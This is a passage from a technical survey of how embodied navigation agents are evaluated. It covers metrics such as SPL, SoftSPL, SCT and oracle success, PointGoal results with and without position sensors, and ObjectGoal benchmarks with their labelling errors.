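This is the score for one episode, and papers report the average over all episodes. d_0 is the distance to the goal at the start of the episode, and d_T is the distance at the end. An agent that starts 10 m away and stops 1 m away has made 90% progress. If it ends farther away than it started, progress is negative. One later version, in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (2021), sets negative progress to zero.

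In *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021), Datta and colleagues tested their agents on 994 episodes in 14 Gibson buildings, with a success radius of 0.2 m. An agent with no position information succeeded in 9.9% of episodes and had an SPL of 0.096, but its SoftSPL was 0.726, against 0.865 for an agent with perfect positioning. It stopped 1.57 m from the goal on average, because it could find its way through a building but could not detect when it had reached the goal. The paper therefore treats SPL as a measure of how well an agent estimates its own position, and SoftSPL as a measure of how well it navigates.

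But SoftSPL alone can rank agents in an order that few users would accept. In a second test, Datta and colleagues added realistic errors to the agents' movements. A classical map-and-plan method succeeded in 70% of episodes and had a SoftSPL of 0.301, while a trained agent without position information had a SoftSPL of 0.515 despite succeeding in only 2.8%. The classical method had the lower SoftSPL because it took long routes, since it chose a random action one time in ten to free itself when stuck.

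Distance to goal, also called navigation error, is simply the average of d_T over all episodes:

$$\text{Distance to goal} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{T,i}$$

Distance to goal is in metres and easy to picture, but a few bad episodes can dominate the average. In one of GPT-6-Astra's runs, the model pushed forward eight times without its view changing, later ran out of actions and finished 35.4 m from the goal. That episode accounts for 0.35 m of the 2.9 m average over 100 tasks. The measure can also hide the difference between arriving and nearly arriving. In Datta and colleagues' test with noisy movements, the classical method finished 1.75 m from the goal on average and had a 70% success rate, while their own retrained agent finished 1.84 m away on average and had a 6% success rate.

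Oracle success counts an episode if the agent came within the success radius at any moment, whether or not it stopped there:

$$\text{Oracle success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(\min_t d_{t,i}\le r\right)$$

Here d_t is the distance to the goal at step t, r is the radius, and the bold 1 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Oracle success is the success rate the agent would have had if something had told it when to stop. Wang and colleagues read a large gap between oracle success and ordinary success as a sign that the agent has trouble stopping.

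*Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports 69.0% oracle success but 57.5% success on instruction following. GPT-6-Astra's gap is much smaller, 83.7% against 81.3%, though in one episode the model entered the goal area, walked on, and declared that it had arrived when it was beside a fire extinguisher 12.3 m away. Liu and colleagues found a wider gap for an ObjectGoal agent searching for kinds of object it had not been trained to find. It came within 0.25 m of the goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in 52%. When they told the same agent at every step which objects were in view and how far away the goal was, its success rose to 89%.

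An agent can improve its oracle success by wandering, because if it walks through every room it will eventually pass the goal, even without recognising it. Anderson and colleagues introduced the stop action to rule out such accidental successes. O2C-Nav has an oracle success of 65.0%, against 51.0% for EvoNav, but O2C-Nav's longer routes may account for part of that lead.

The measures for failed episodes can give completely conflicting results. For example, suppose four invented agents each attempt four episodes, all with a shortest path of 10 m and a success radius of 0.36 m.

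| Agent | Success rate | SPL | SoftSPL | Distance to goal | Oracle success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: arrives twice by the best path, stops 1 m short twice | 50% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.5 m | 50% |
| B: arrives every time after walking 20 m | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 m | 100% |
| C: walks half of the best path and stops, every time | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 5 m | 0% |
| D: walks through the goal and stops 10 m beyond it, every time | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 m | 100% |

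SoftSPL puts B, which always arrives, level with C, which never does. Oracle success puts B level with D.

### Counting time instead of distance

Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, set out to repair SPL's indifference to turning and speed. Their measure, SCT, keeps the structure of SPL and replaces metres with seconds. For one episode it is

$$\text{SCT} = S\cdot\frac{T}{\max(C,\ T)}$$

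where C is the time the agent took and T is the shortest time in which a robot with that way of moving could have reached the goal. Pauses and unnecessary turns now lower the score.

The shortest route is often not the quickest. Habitat's usual agent can only drive straight or turn on the spot, so it has to stop at every corner. Many real wheeled robots can turn while driving and take corners in a curve, which is longer but faster. Yokoyama and colleagues trained both kinds of agent in Habitat for 150 million steps, with the same top speeds of 0.25 m/s and 10 degrees per second. They then tested both on 497 episodes in seven Gibson buildings not used in training.

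The study compared the agents on the 87% of episodes that all of them solved, so that differences in success would not affect the result. The agent that halts had an SPL of 0.949 and an SCT of 0.718, while the best agent that drives in curves had an SPL of 0.916 and an SCT of 0.937. SPL therefore ranked the slower agent higher.

The team repeated the comparison with a real robot in an apartment, on two routes with three runs each. The robot took 48 seconds on average when it drove in curves and 74 when it halted along the way, over almost the same distance (6.95 m and 6.81 m). SCT was 0.57 with curves and 0.37 with halts. SPL was again higher with halts, 0.91 against 0.89, but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The difference in time is larger than that variation, although two routes are a small test.

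T is the hard part of SCT to compute. The navigation mesh gives the shortest route but not how fast a robot can turn, so Yokoyama and colleagues wrote a separate search program. It picks random points on the floor, joins them with curves the robot could drive at full speed, and keeps the quickest chain it finds. The resulting T is approximate and applies only to robots with the same speeds and steering, so a slow robot with an SCT of 0.9 may well take longer than a fast one with 0.5. Failed episodes still count as zero.

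Success weighted by number of actions is a simpler alternative that penalises extra turns without modelling the robot's speed. Yokoyama and colleagues object that its ideal number of actions still comes from the shortest route, so it keeps part of SPL's bias.

### What papers report now

Most papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on success rate and SPL. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) calls these the standard ObjectGoal metrics and lists task time separately, as a property of the system. *From reactive to cognitive* (2025) and *NavOL* use only these two metrics for navigation. Liu and colleagues report SPL only in an appendix because they consider it unfair to compare a search with the shortest path.

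Instruction-following papers usually report distance to goal and oracle success alongside success rate and SPL. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports that its system, AlphaNav, achieved 53.3% success, an SPL of 0.493, 62.2% oracle success and an average final distance of 5.64 m from the goal on 1,839 episodes in 11 unfamiliar buildings. Dai and colleagues also compare the agent's path with the route described in the instructions, since an agent can reach the goal by the wrong route. In one successful episode, GPT-6-Astra looked into the wrong bedroom, returned to the kitchen and then found the right one. Its SPL for that episode was 0.412, so it walked about 2.4 times the shortest distance.

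*How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) shows why a paper needs to state its stop rule even when it reports all the usual numbers. The paper's evaluation software also counted an episode as a success if the agent was within 3 m of the goal when its 100 steps ran out, so the paper uses a separate term, autonomous completion, for episodes in which the agent deliberately stopped within that distance.

Outside these two tasks, *How Far Are Large Multimodal Models from Human-Level Spatial Action?* (2026), a benchmark for flying through cities, reports success rate, SPL and distance to goal. *ADAPT* (2026), on robots that follow sounds through dark industrial buildings, adds success weighted by number of actions. Wu and colleagues report collision rate and new floor area covered per metre travelled.

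SoftSPL and SCT have not been widely adopted. Neither is among the measures these papers define or the nine in Wang and colleagues' survey. Of the additional measures that Anderson and colleagues asked for in 2018, distance to goal is common, time and contact appear occasionally, and energy is on none of these lists.

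## PointGoal: reaching a coordinate

In PointGoal, an agent must reach a point a given number of metres ahead and to one side, in a building it has never entered. In 2019 the best learned agent of Savva and colleagues succeeded in 89% of the Gibson test episodes. By 2021 agents trained in HM3D's buildings succeeded in all of them. Between those years, the Habitat Challenge removed the sensor that gave agents their position, and one agent's success rate fell from 99.6% to 0.3%.

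### The task as Habitat defines it

Savva and colleagues found that earlier PointGoal papers either did not report small choices that affect the results or made them differently from one another, so they fixed the rules. The agent moves in steps of 0.25 m, turns 10 degrees at a time, and must stop within 0.2 m of the goal in at most 500 actions. The start and the goal are on the same floor, and the shortest path between them is 1 to 30 m long.

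The goal is static: the agent receives the coordinates once, relative to its starting position. Some earlier work updated them after every step, but a real robot is unlikely to receive such updates. The static goal did not put the 2019 agents at a disadvantage, because each one had an error-free GPS and compass. Suppose the goal is 5 m ahead and 3 m to the left, and the sensor shows that the agent has moved 2 m ahead and 1 m to the left. Then 3 m ahead and 2 m to the left remain. The agent can do this subtraction at every step, so it always has the direction of the goal and can tell when it has arrived. Savva and colleagues treated the GPS and compass as sensors rather than as part of the task, so later tests could remove them without changing the task.

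*Habitat: A Platform for Embodied AI Research* also discards most episodes in which the shortest path is less than 1.1 times the straight-line distance, because an agent with nothing in its way only has to turn and walk. This cut the share of nearly straight episodes in Gibson from 37% to 10%, and every score was higher without this filter. Even after the filtering, a hand-written program that turns towards the goal and walks forward succeeded in 23% of Gibson episodes and 12% of Matterport3D episodes.

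### Learned agents against a classical map

The 2019 experiments compared learned agents with a classical robotics method, SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a robot builds a map while working out its position on it. Datta and colleagues, who used the same program a year later, explain that it turns each depth image into points in space, projects them onto a grid of 10 cm squares, and marks any square with at least 128 points as an obstacle. It locates the robot on the grid by tracking the camera's movement from image to image. A planner then finds the shortest route to the goal, and the robot heads for a point at least half a metre along it.

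The learned agents had no such components. A neural network used the image and the direction of the goal to choose an action, and reinforcement learning adjusted the network over 75 million steps. The table gives the test results from Savva and colleagues.

| Agent | Gibson success | Gibson SPL | Matterport3D success | Matterport3D SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, walks towards the goal | 23% | 0.23 | 12% | 0.12 |
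| Learned, no camera | 62% | 0.42 | 35% | 0.25 |
| Learned, colour camera | 64% | 0.46 | 42% | 0.30 |
| Learned, depth camera | 89% | 0.79 | 69% | 0.54 |
| Learned, colour and depth | 80% | 0.70 | 53% | 0.42 |
| Classical SLAM, colour and depth | 62% | 0.51 | 47% | 0.39 |

The learned agent with a depth camera overtook the classical method during training, but the one with only a colour camera never did, so the claim that learning beats mapping held only for agents with depth. Savva and colleagues noted that they had compared only one example of each approach and could not say which was better in principle.

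Adding a colour camera to a depth camera made the learned agent worse. This pointed to a weakness in training, since an agent could ignore the colour image. Savva and colleagues suggested that PointGoal only requires an agent to find free space, which a depth image shows directly, while colour varies so much between houses that a network easily overfits to its training buildings. Wijmans, Essa and Batra (2020) repeated the experiment with the same 75 million steps in *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget*. They replaced the small three-layer image network with an 18-layer one and dropped a common step in the training calculation that turned out to make learning unstable. In Matterport3D's validation buildings, the gap between the depth-only agent and the agent with both cameras shrank from 0.13 to 0.02 SPL.

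Savva and colleagues also tested each agent in the scene set it had not trained in. The depth agent trained in Gibson scored 0.79 in Gibson and 0.68 in Matterport3D. The one trained in Matterport3D scored 0.54 in Matterport3D's test buildings and 0.56 in Gibson's, so training in Gibson gave the better result in both sets. Gibson's buildings are smaller and its episodes shorter, so an untrained agent reaches the goal by chance more often and learns faster. With more training, the order might have been different.

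The paper concluded that only agents with depth sensors transfer well. When the Gibson-trained agents were moved to Matterport3D, the one with both colour and depth cameras lost more than the depth agent. Its score fell from 0.70 to 0.53. The colour agent lost only 0.06, but it started at 0.46.

### Near-perfect scores

The 2019 agents were still improving when their training ended. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) set out to find where the improvement would stop. DD-PPO spreads reinforcement learning over many graphics cards. Each card runs its own copies of Habitat, collects experience and calculates how the network should change. The cards then average these changes, and all apply the average. Some buildings take much longer to simulate than others, so once 60% of the cards have finished collecting experience, the rest stop early and use what they have.

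The team used 64 GPUs to train an agent for 2.5 billion steps in under three days, which would take a person 80 years at one step per second. The best depth agent reached an SPL of 0.948 and succeeded in 98.0% of test episodes. A version trained on a different mix of buildings had a slightly lower SPL but a 99.6% success rate. The colour agent's SPL rose from 0.47 in the 2019 experiments to 0.920. Agents had reached 90% of their peak performance by about 100 million steps, so nearly all of the computing went into the last 10% of performance.

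An agent can reach an SPL that high in a new building, without a map, only if it makes almost no wrong turns and enters almost no dead ends. Wijmans and colleagues proposed that the agent had learned regularities in how people lay out homes and offices. They released the trained network and called the task essentially solved for agents with a GPS and compass.

Average SPL hides some mistakes, because a detour on a long route lowers it only slightly. On a set of longer episodes, the DD-PPO agent averaged 0.92, but more than half of its routes were noticeably longer than the shortest one, and those averaged 0.85. The agent also did poorly where the route went slightly up or down stairs. In one building, an entire wall was missing from the scan, and the agent almost never got out of that spot once it had entered.

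Near-perfect navigation was also possible without learning. A hand-designed map-and-plan program that the team used for comparison had a test SPL of 0.89 and succeeded in 97.6% of validation episodes. The classical program in the 2019 experiments had an SPL of 0.51 in Gibson's buildings, so comparisons between learning and mapping depend heavily on which mapping program is used. The learned agent was better at getting past obstacles it had not detected. After repeated collisions, the map-and-plan program turned around and moved 1.25 m away to get the obstacle into view, while the learned agent usually got around it without much of a detour.

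Li, Debnath and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Model-Free and Model-Based Learning-Informed Planning for PointGoal Navigation*, tested a planner with no learned components. It maps the floor it has seen and marks the frontiers, where known floor meets unexplored space. It then assumes all unexplored space is empty and heads for the frontier that gives the shortest total route to the goal. In Matterport3D's test buildings, with exact position information, it succeeded in 75.9% of episodes, compared with 89.0% for a DD-PPO agent. Most of the gap came from errors in the planner's map. With an error-free map of what it had seen, it succeeded in 87.5% of episodes, though its SPL was 0.705, compared with 0.80 for DD-PPO. A second version used a network, trained on only 230,000 images, to predict which frontiers led to dead ends. With an error-free map, it reached 88.2% success and an SPL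 of 0.747.

An agent that always knows the direction to the goal and reliably detects nearby walls can therefore solve most PointGoal episodes. Training mainly helps it guess better which way around the walls is shorter.

### Agents that cannot see

In the 2019 results, an agent with no camera scored nearly as well as the one with a colour camera, so vision may have mattered less than the name "embodied vision" suggests. The DD-PPO team trained the same kind of blind agent for longer, and it succeeded in 94.7% of Gibson test episodes with an SPL of 0.676.

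Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, investigated how this was possible using an agent that sensed only its own motion. They trained it for about 2 billion steps in 483 Gibson and Matterport3D buildings. In 1,008 test episodes in 18 other Matterport3D buildings, it reached the goal 95.1% of the time. An agent with a depth camera, trained on HM3D, succeeded in 94.0% of episodes on Matterport3D, a difference within the margin of error. The blind agent could take long detours because it had 2,000 actions per episode, four times the 2019 limit. Its SPL was 0.629, against 0.830 for the agent with a depth camera.

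The blind agent finds walls by walking into them. When a forward step moves it less than it should, it has hit something, and it then follows the wall until it can head for the goal again. Wijmans and colleagues could tell from the network's memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision.

This resembles Bug algorithms, an old family of robot programs that head straight for the goal and follow any wall they meet until they are past it. The team wrote one and told it at each wall whether left or right was shorter. It succeeded in every episode, with an SPL of 0.46. The learned blind agent took shorter routes without this information.

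The blind agent relied on its memory to do this. It almost never succeeded when it could access only the current step, and its performance kept improving until its memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 m of walking. In another experiment, the team let an agent finish an episode, copied its memory into a second blind agent and sent the second agent from the same start to the same goal. The second agent's SPL was 0.85, and it cut out detours that the first had made, sometimes by crossing floor the first had never touched. A control agent that started with an empty memory scored 0.13 lower, so the copied memory accounts for more than half of the improvement over the first agent. The researchers also trained a network to draw a rough floor plan from the memory. They found no clear evidence of such a plan in the memories of agents with a depth camera, which can see the walls and have less need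 to remember them.

Training in many buildings was essential for success in new ones. A blind agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes and succeeded every time there, but never succeeded in a new building.

A high PointGoal success rate is weak evidence that an agent can see. SPL is better evidence, especially on long routes. In the DD-PPO experiments, the blind agent did well when it mostly had to turn and walk straight, but on routes of 20 to 25 m its SPL was about 0.3, compared with 0.95 for the depth agent.

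### Removing the position sensor

GPS is too imprecise indoors to guide a robot to within 20 cm of a target, and a real robot's wheels slip. The 2020 Habitat Challenge changed the task to reflect both problems.

| | 2019 rules | 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Position and heading | Exact GPS and compass | No sensor |
| Movement | Exact | Random errors, modelled on a small wheeled robot, the LoCoBot |
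| Images | Clean | Simulated camera noise |
| Turning step | 10 degrees | About 30 degrees |
| Body width | 0.2 m | 0.36 m |
| Success radius | 0.2 m | 0.36 m |
| Moving into a wall | Agent slides along it | Agent stops |

On the leaderboard in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), the near-perfect agent succeeded in only 0.3% of episodes, and the team that won in 2020 succeeded in 29.0%.

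Nearly all of the difficulty came from the missing position sensor. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* tested an agent with noisy images and noisy movement but exact position. The agent succeeded in 99.8% of Gibson validation episodes. Its SPL was 0.80, because small errors in every movement kept it from following the shortest route exactly. A planner with the complete floor map scored 0.84 under the same noise.

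Without the sensor, the agent's errors in tracking its own movement add up. If its heading estimate is off by 3 degrees, its position estimate will be off by about half a metre after it moves 10 m, which is more than the success radius.

Without a GPS and compass, an agent can estimate its position by dead reckoning, adding up the moves it has commanded. Datta and colleagues tested this with movements that contained no random errors, and the agent succeeded in only 31% of episodes, compared with 95% for an agent with a GPS and compass. Collisions caused the gap, because an agent that commands a 0.25 m step and hits a door frame after 0.1 m still counts the full step and never corrects the error.

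Visual odometry, which estimates one's own motion from images, can detect when the agent has moved less than intended. A network compares two consecutive images and estimates how far the agent moved and turned. The program uses this estimate to update the goal's position relative to the agent, then passes that position to the navigation network as if it came from a GPS. The two networks train separately, so researchers can add odometry to a navigation network that already works with exact positions. Adding odometry raised success from 31% to 54% in Datta and colleagues' noise-free test.

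Zhao and colleagues made the method work under the noisy 2020 rules. They trained separate odometry networks for moving forward, turning left and turning right, because these actions change the view in very different ways. They also trained the turning networks to estimate the exact reverse motion when the images from before and after a turn are swapped. Changes like these raised validation success from 61% to 81%. On the 2020 challenge test, their agent succeeded in 71.7% of episodes. The best previous entry, which built a map, had reached 64.5% and took more than six times as long to run.

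*Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* raised success in Gibson's validation buildings from 64% to 96%, mostly by using more data. This is close to the 99.8% achieved by the agent given its exact position. The paper increased the training set from 500,000 image pairs to 5 million and used a larger network, which also received the agent's last action. It also mirrored the images left to right, which in effect adds a reversed copy of each house.

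In the 2021 challenge, the agent reached 94% success and an SPL of 0.74. The paper presents the success rate as a rise from 71%, but that figure comes from the 2020 leaderboard. Zhao and colleagues' method reached 78% on the 2021 test, so the gain on the same test is 16 points.

The odometry generalizes poorly. In Matterport3D's buildings, the same agent succeeded in 79% of episodes, compared with 94% when it was given its exact position. The navigation network had learned behavior that works in most buildings, but the odometry network had partly learned the appearance of Gibson's scans. The odometry network had also learned the movements of one particular robot, and on a real LoCoBot the agent succeeded in only one of nine runs.

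### Where the task stands

When agents are given their exact position, PointGoal is solved in Gibson's buildings and nearly solved in larger ones. When they are not, the results published up to 2022 are high in buildings that resemble the training set and much lower elsewhere. By 2023 the Habitat Challenge had switched to finding objects, and PointGoal is now used more often as a quick test of something else. Habitat-GS, for example, used it in 2026 to compare meshes with Gaussian splats. Its agents trained for a fiftieth as many steps as DD-PPO's, so their lower success rates do not contradict the near-perfect results.

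When an agent has a GPS and compass, its PointGoal score measures how well it moves through an unfamiliar space towards a goal whose direction it knows. The agent does not have to recognize objects or rooms, and it does not need a camera just to reach the goal. Without the GPS and compass, the score depends mostly on how accurately the agent tracks its own movement.

Getting to a coordinate is still a useful skill for other tasks. The DD-PPO team froze a trained PointGoal agent, added a small planner that gave it a new coordinate at every step, and trained the planner to get as far from the starting point as possible. The combined system did better than an agent that kept the trained image network but had to learn how to move from scratch. The planner decides where to go, which PointGoal leaves out.

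## ObjectGoal: finding a named object

In ObjectGoal, an agent must find any object of a given kind, such as a chair or toilet, in an unfamiliar building, with only the word for that kind of object to go on. Batra and colleagues saw this as the first step towards interacting with the object, such as picking it up or opening it.

### The task and what it adds to PointGoal

To succeed, the agent has to stop within 1 m of the object, at a spot from which the object could be seen, but the agent doesn't have to be facing it. Batra and colleagues thought this rule suited tests of finding the way to an object. RoboTHOR's 2020 competition was stricter, requiring the object to be in the camera's view.

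The list of categories is part of the task's definition because it affects how hard the objects are to recognise. The 2020 Habitat Challenge used 21 of Matterport3D's 40 categories, leaving out those that are hard to define visually, such as doorways and windows. By 2022 the challenge used only six, according to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022). Tests in HM3D's buildings also use six, which *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) lists as chair, bed, plant, toilet, sofa and TV monitor. Matterport3D's 21 include smaller or more easily confused objects, such as towels, cushions and chests of drawers.

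The agent has a colour camera, a depth camera and an exact GPS and compass. It isn't given the object's coordinates, so the GPS and compass only help it keep track of where it has been. Within 500 actions, it has to guess which room the object is in, search room by room without going over the same ground, and recognise the object. It may also have to use stairs, since about 65% of the HM3D test buildings and 73% of the Matterport3D ones have several floors, according to *LERR-Nav* (2026).

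*BeliefMapNav* (2025) suggests which of these demands are hardest. Its system keeps a 3D map of where the target is likely to be. On HM3D, 48% of its failures came from the object detector, which missed the target or mistook something else for it. In another 37%, the target was on a different floor from the starting point, and the system was poor at recognising and climbing stairs. Only 13% were failures to find the target on the starting floor.

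### Why a good search still has a low SPL

In ObjectGoal, SPL compares the agent's path with the shortest route to the nearest object of the target category. The agent could reliably take that route only if it already knew where the object was.

Suppose a bed is 8 m down one of two corridors, and nothing shows which. If the agent picks the right corridor, it walks 8 m and scores 1. If it picks the wrong one, it walks 6 m before it can see there is no bed, 6 m back, and then 8 m to the bed, so it scores 8/20 = 0.4. Since both cases are equally likely, even the best search averages 0.7. With three such corridors, an agent that tries the right one last scores 8/32 = 0.25, and the average falls to 0.55.

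Knowledge about homes can raise the average. An agent that can tell from the carpet or the light which corridor probably leads to bedrooms, and is right 80% of the time, averages 0.88. SPL therefore rewards good guesses, but the highest possible score depends on how well the visible clues in each building predict where the object is, and nobody knows that score for a whole test set.

Buildings with several objects of the same kind lower the score further. If the nearest chair is 4 m from the start and the agent finds a different one after walking 12 m, its SPL is 0.33, although it completed the task.

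*What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people found the object in 98% of episodes but had an SPL of only 0.533. This suggests that the practical ceiling on SPL is low.

Liu and colleagues propose a variant of SPL that replaces the shortest route with the path an exploring program takes in the same episode. The program heads for the edges of unexplored space until it can approach an object of the right kind. On their corrected test with unfamiliar categories, their system has an SPL of 0.365 and scores 0.507 on the variant. The new reference is fairer on average, but it depends on luck. In the two-corridor example, if the program picked the right corridor, an agent that picked the wrong one would still score 0.4. If the program picked the wrong one, any agent that found the bed within 20 m would score 1.

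### How agents search

Some agents are neural networks that learn the whole task, from camera image to movement. Many recent ones start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from large amounts of images and text, and learn to copy recorded searches. Liu and colleagues trained an agent on about 3.1 million such recordings.

Modular agents divide the work between separate programs. An object detector labels what the camera sees, and the agent uses the depth image to place those labels on a floor map. Another program, either learned or hand-written, picks a spot on the map to visit, and a planner plans a route there.

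A third group uses pretrained models without any training on the task, an approach called zero-shot navigation. VLFM, a common baseline, scores each frontier (the edge of unexplored space) by how well the view there matches the name of the object. *MarvisNav* draws the possible routes onto the camera image at each junction, colours each one to show whether unexplored space remains beyond it, and asks a vision-language model to choose. On HM3D, the system succeeded in 81.2% of episodes with these colours, 73.6% with a written list of recently visited places instead, and 71.9% with no record of what it had explored. The form of the record therefore mattered as well as its content.

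Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, removed the map and the planner. They gave each of fourteen commercial models a single colour camera and a few movement commands, and had the model control when to look, move and stop.

Zero-shot systems that build maps often rely on the simulator's exact depth images. In *ERA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced VLFM's depth sensor with depth estimated from colour images. The estimates were off by only about 10% on average, but success on HM3D fell from 68.2% to 10.8%. Estimates of the same wall differed between viewing positions, and the map kept all of them, so the mapped walls thickened until they blocked passages. With no frontier left to visit, VLFM ended its search. Huang and colleagues let later views erase earlier obstacles and kept the agent moving when it ran out of frontiers, which raised VLFM's success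 rate to 61.7%. Their complete system reached 70.1%.

### Results in 2026

The table gives success rates in percent. HM3D has two test sets. Version 1 has 2,000 episodes in 20 buildings, and version 2 has 1,000 episodes in 36 buildings. The Matterport3D test set has 2,195 episodes in 11 buildings. Zhou and colleagues took the figures for VLingNav, a trained model, from the VLingNav paper.

| System | Date | Gibson | HM3D v1 | HM3D v2 | Matterport3D |
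|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, Wang and colleagues | 2025 | 84.4 | 55.4 | – | – |
| VLingNav, trained | 2026 | – | 79.1 | 83.0 | 58.9 |
| Trained, Liu and colleagues | October 2026 | – | – | 83.0 | 49.9 |
| Zero-shot, *MarvisNav* | October 2026 | – | 60.5 | 81.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | – | 81 | 91 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | – | 80 | 88 | 69 |
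| Human volunteers, Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | – | 85 | 89 | 71 |

General-purpose models score highest here, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better than the volunteer on HM3D's second version. However, these figures come from 100 episodes per test set, so a gap of two or three points can easily be chance. Zhou and colleagues also could not check whether the companies had trained their models on these benchmarks.

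Zhou and colleagues also used a more lenient success rule. They allowed a stop within 1 m of a valid viewpoint, whereas Habitat's own evaluator requires 0.1 m. Since a viewpoint can itself be 1 m from the object, an agent could succeed almost 2 m away. One volunteer per test set, without a research background, attempted the same 100 episodes. Under the 0.1 m rule, the volunteers succeeded in 43% and 55% of episodes on the two HM3D versions and 29% on Matterport3D, although all of them believed they had found the object more than 95% of the time. An agent trained under the strict rule can learn how close it needs to stand, but a person may consider the object found once they see it.

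Scores also depend on the HM3D version. MarvisNav scores about 21 points higher on version 2 than on version 1. *FOM-Nav* (2025) attributes its own higher scores on version 2 to better labels, though the buildings and episodes also differ. Papers sometimes confuse the two versions. *MarvisNav* lists a 73.7% success rate for the trained model Uni-NaVid under version 2, while Zhou and colleagues list the same figure under version 1. Even on the same version, a system's results vary with who ran it. VLFM's success rate is 63.6% in *MarvisNav*, 64.7% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 68.2% in Huang and colleagues' tests.

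### Which parts of a modular agent matter

Wang and colleagues changed one part of a modular agent at a time and tested each version in five Gibson buildings. They began with a hand-written rule that sends the agent towards randomly chosen corners of its map. With a general-purpose object detector, the agent succeeded in 77.7% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.409. With a version of the detector that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on Gibson images, these scores rose to 83.8% and 0.476.

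The best policy trained by reinforcement learning with the same kind of map reached 84.4% and 0.482. Learning where to search gained less than a percentage point over a rule that uses no information about where people keep things. The type of neural network made almost no difference either (83.8% against 83.7%).

Simple hand-written fixes helped more than that. A rule for getting out of tight corners raised the trained agent's success from 81.3% to 84.4%. Another rule kept a second trained agent heading for the same destination until it arrived or had failed to for a long time, which raised its SPL from 0.433 to 0.475.

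The usual limit of 500 actions hides some differences, because a slow search can still succeed. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried a limit of five times the actions needed to walk the distance to the target and turn one full circle. With 0.25 m steps and 30-degree turns, the limit for a target 8 m away is 5 × (32 + 12) = 220 actions. Under this limit, the trained agent's success rate fell from 84.4% to 69.6%.

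For comparison with humans, five robotics researchers who had never worked on ObjectGoal practised in the training buildings and then controlled the agent. They had the same colour and depth images and the same actions as the trained agent, and no map. They succeeded in 98.0% of episodes and finished 0.26 m from the target on average, against 0.74 m for the trained agent. Dividing SPL by success rate gives the average path efficiency in successful episodes, which was 0.54 for the people and 0.57 for the agent. So the people's advantage was in finding the object more often, though their efficiency figure may include harder episodes that the agent failed.

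The researchers attempted only a subset of the test episodes, because people remember a building's layout after a few visits. They chose a subset on which the trained agent scored about the same as on the full set. There were only five test buildings, so the researchers may still have recognised some rooms, whereas the agent starts every episode with an empty map. Their 98% may therefore be somewhat high for a first visit, but this probably does not explain the whole gap of almost 14 points.

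Recognition again appears to be the main cause of the agent's failures. Wang and colleagues inspected 1,000 episodes by hand and found 120 real failures. The detector caused 68 of them, most often by mistaking a bed for a sofa. The agent got stuck in 17, ran out of actions before it had explored enough in 15, and lost the target by going to the wrong floor in 11. In 21 further episodes the agent had found the object, but Habitat's rule counted the episode as a failure.

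The study covers modular agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether better search strategies would help other kinds of agent. The detectors ranked in the same order on HM3D as on Gibson, and the hand-written fixes helped on both.

### Correct finds that count as failures

Habitat checks a stop against labels that people added to the scans, so an agent can find the object and still fail if its label is missing. In one of Zhou and colleagues' HM3D episodes, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in front of an unlabelled television, and the episode counted as a failure because the nearest labelled one was 11.3 m away. In a Matterport3D episode, the model stopped beside a kitchen island with the sink in view, but all the valid viewpoints were on other sides of the island, the nearest 1.61 m away. *STRIVE* (2025) shows more unlabelled targets in both scene sets. *FOM-Nav* found that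 some viewpoints in HM3D's second version were at the wrong height, which made correct stops fail, and solved this by measuring only horizontal distance.

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 63 ObjectGoal failures by Opus 5.5. In 39 the target was visible, in 16 the search was unfinished, and in five the model had gone to the wrong object. An AI model did much of this review, and no person checked it independently. The team also calculated a second success rate that also counts stops where an object of the right category appears in any of the last three images. On Matterport3D, this raised Opus 5.5's rate from 69% to 88% and the volunteer's from 71% to 85%. The second rate is probably too generous, since an agent can see a chair across the room without having gone to it.

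Wrong labels can also create false successes. If a bench is labeled a sofa, an agent sent to find a sofa succeeds by stopping at the bench, and one that correctly ignores the bench may fail. Liu and colleagues checked labels against images and removed 23% of the episodes in one HM3D test. They kept 1,078 of Matterport3D's 2,195 episodes, though some of the removed episodes had no reachable target under their own stricter rule.

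Failing to stop is a separate problem, because an agent can search well and still score nothing. Liu and colleagues ran 3,000 episodes with an agent that often reached its goal without stopping. In 536 of them, it came within 0.25 m of a valid viewpoint but walked on until it had used up its 500 actions. In 183 more, it came equally close but later stopped in the wrong place.

Agents sometimes succeed largely by luck. Matterport3D's buildings contain about four objects per category on average, so an agent that covers enough floor will often find one without knowing where to look. The random-corner rule succeeded in 83.8% of Gibson episodes this way. A high success rate is therefore good evidence that an agent can explore and recognise objects, but weak evidence that it knows where people keep them. The shorter action limit tests that knowledge better.

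### Larger vocabularies and several goals

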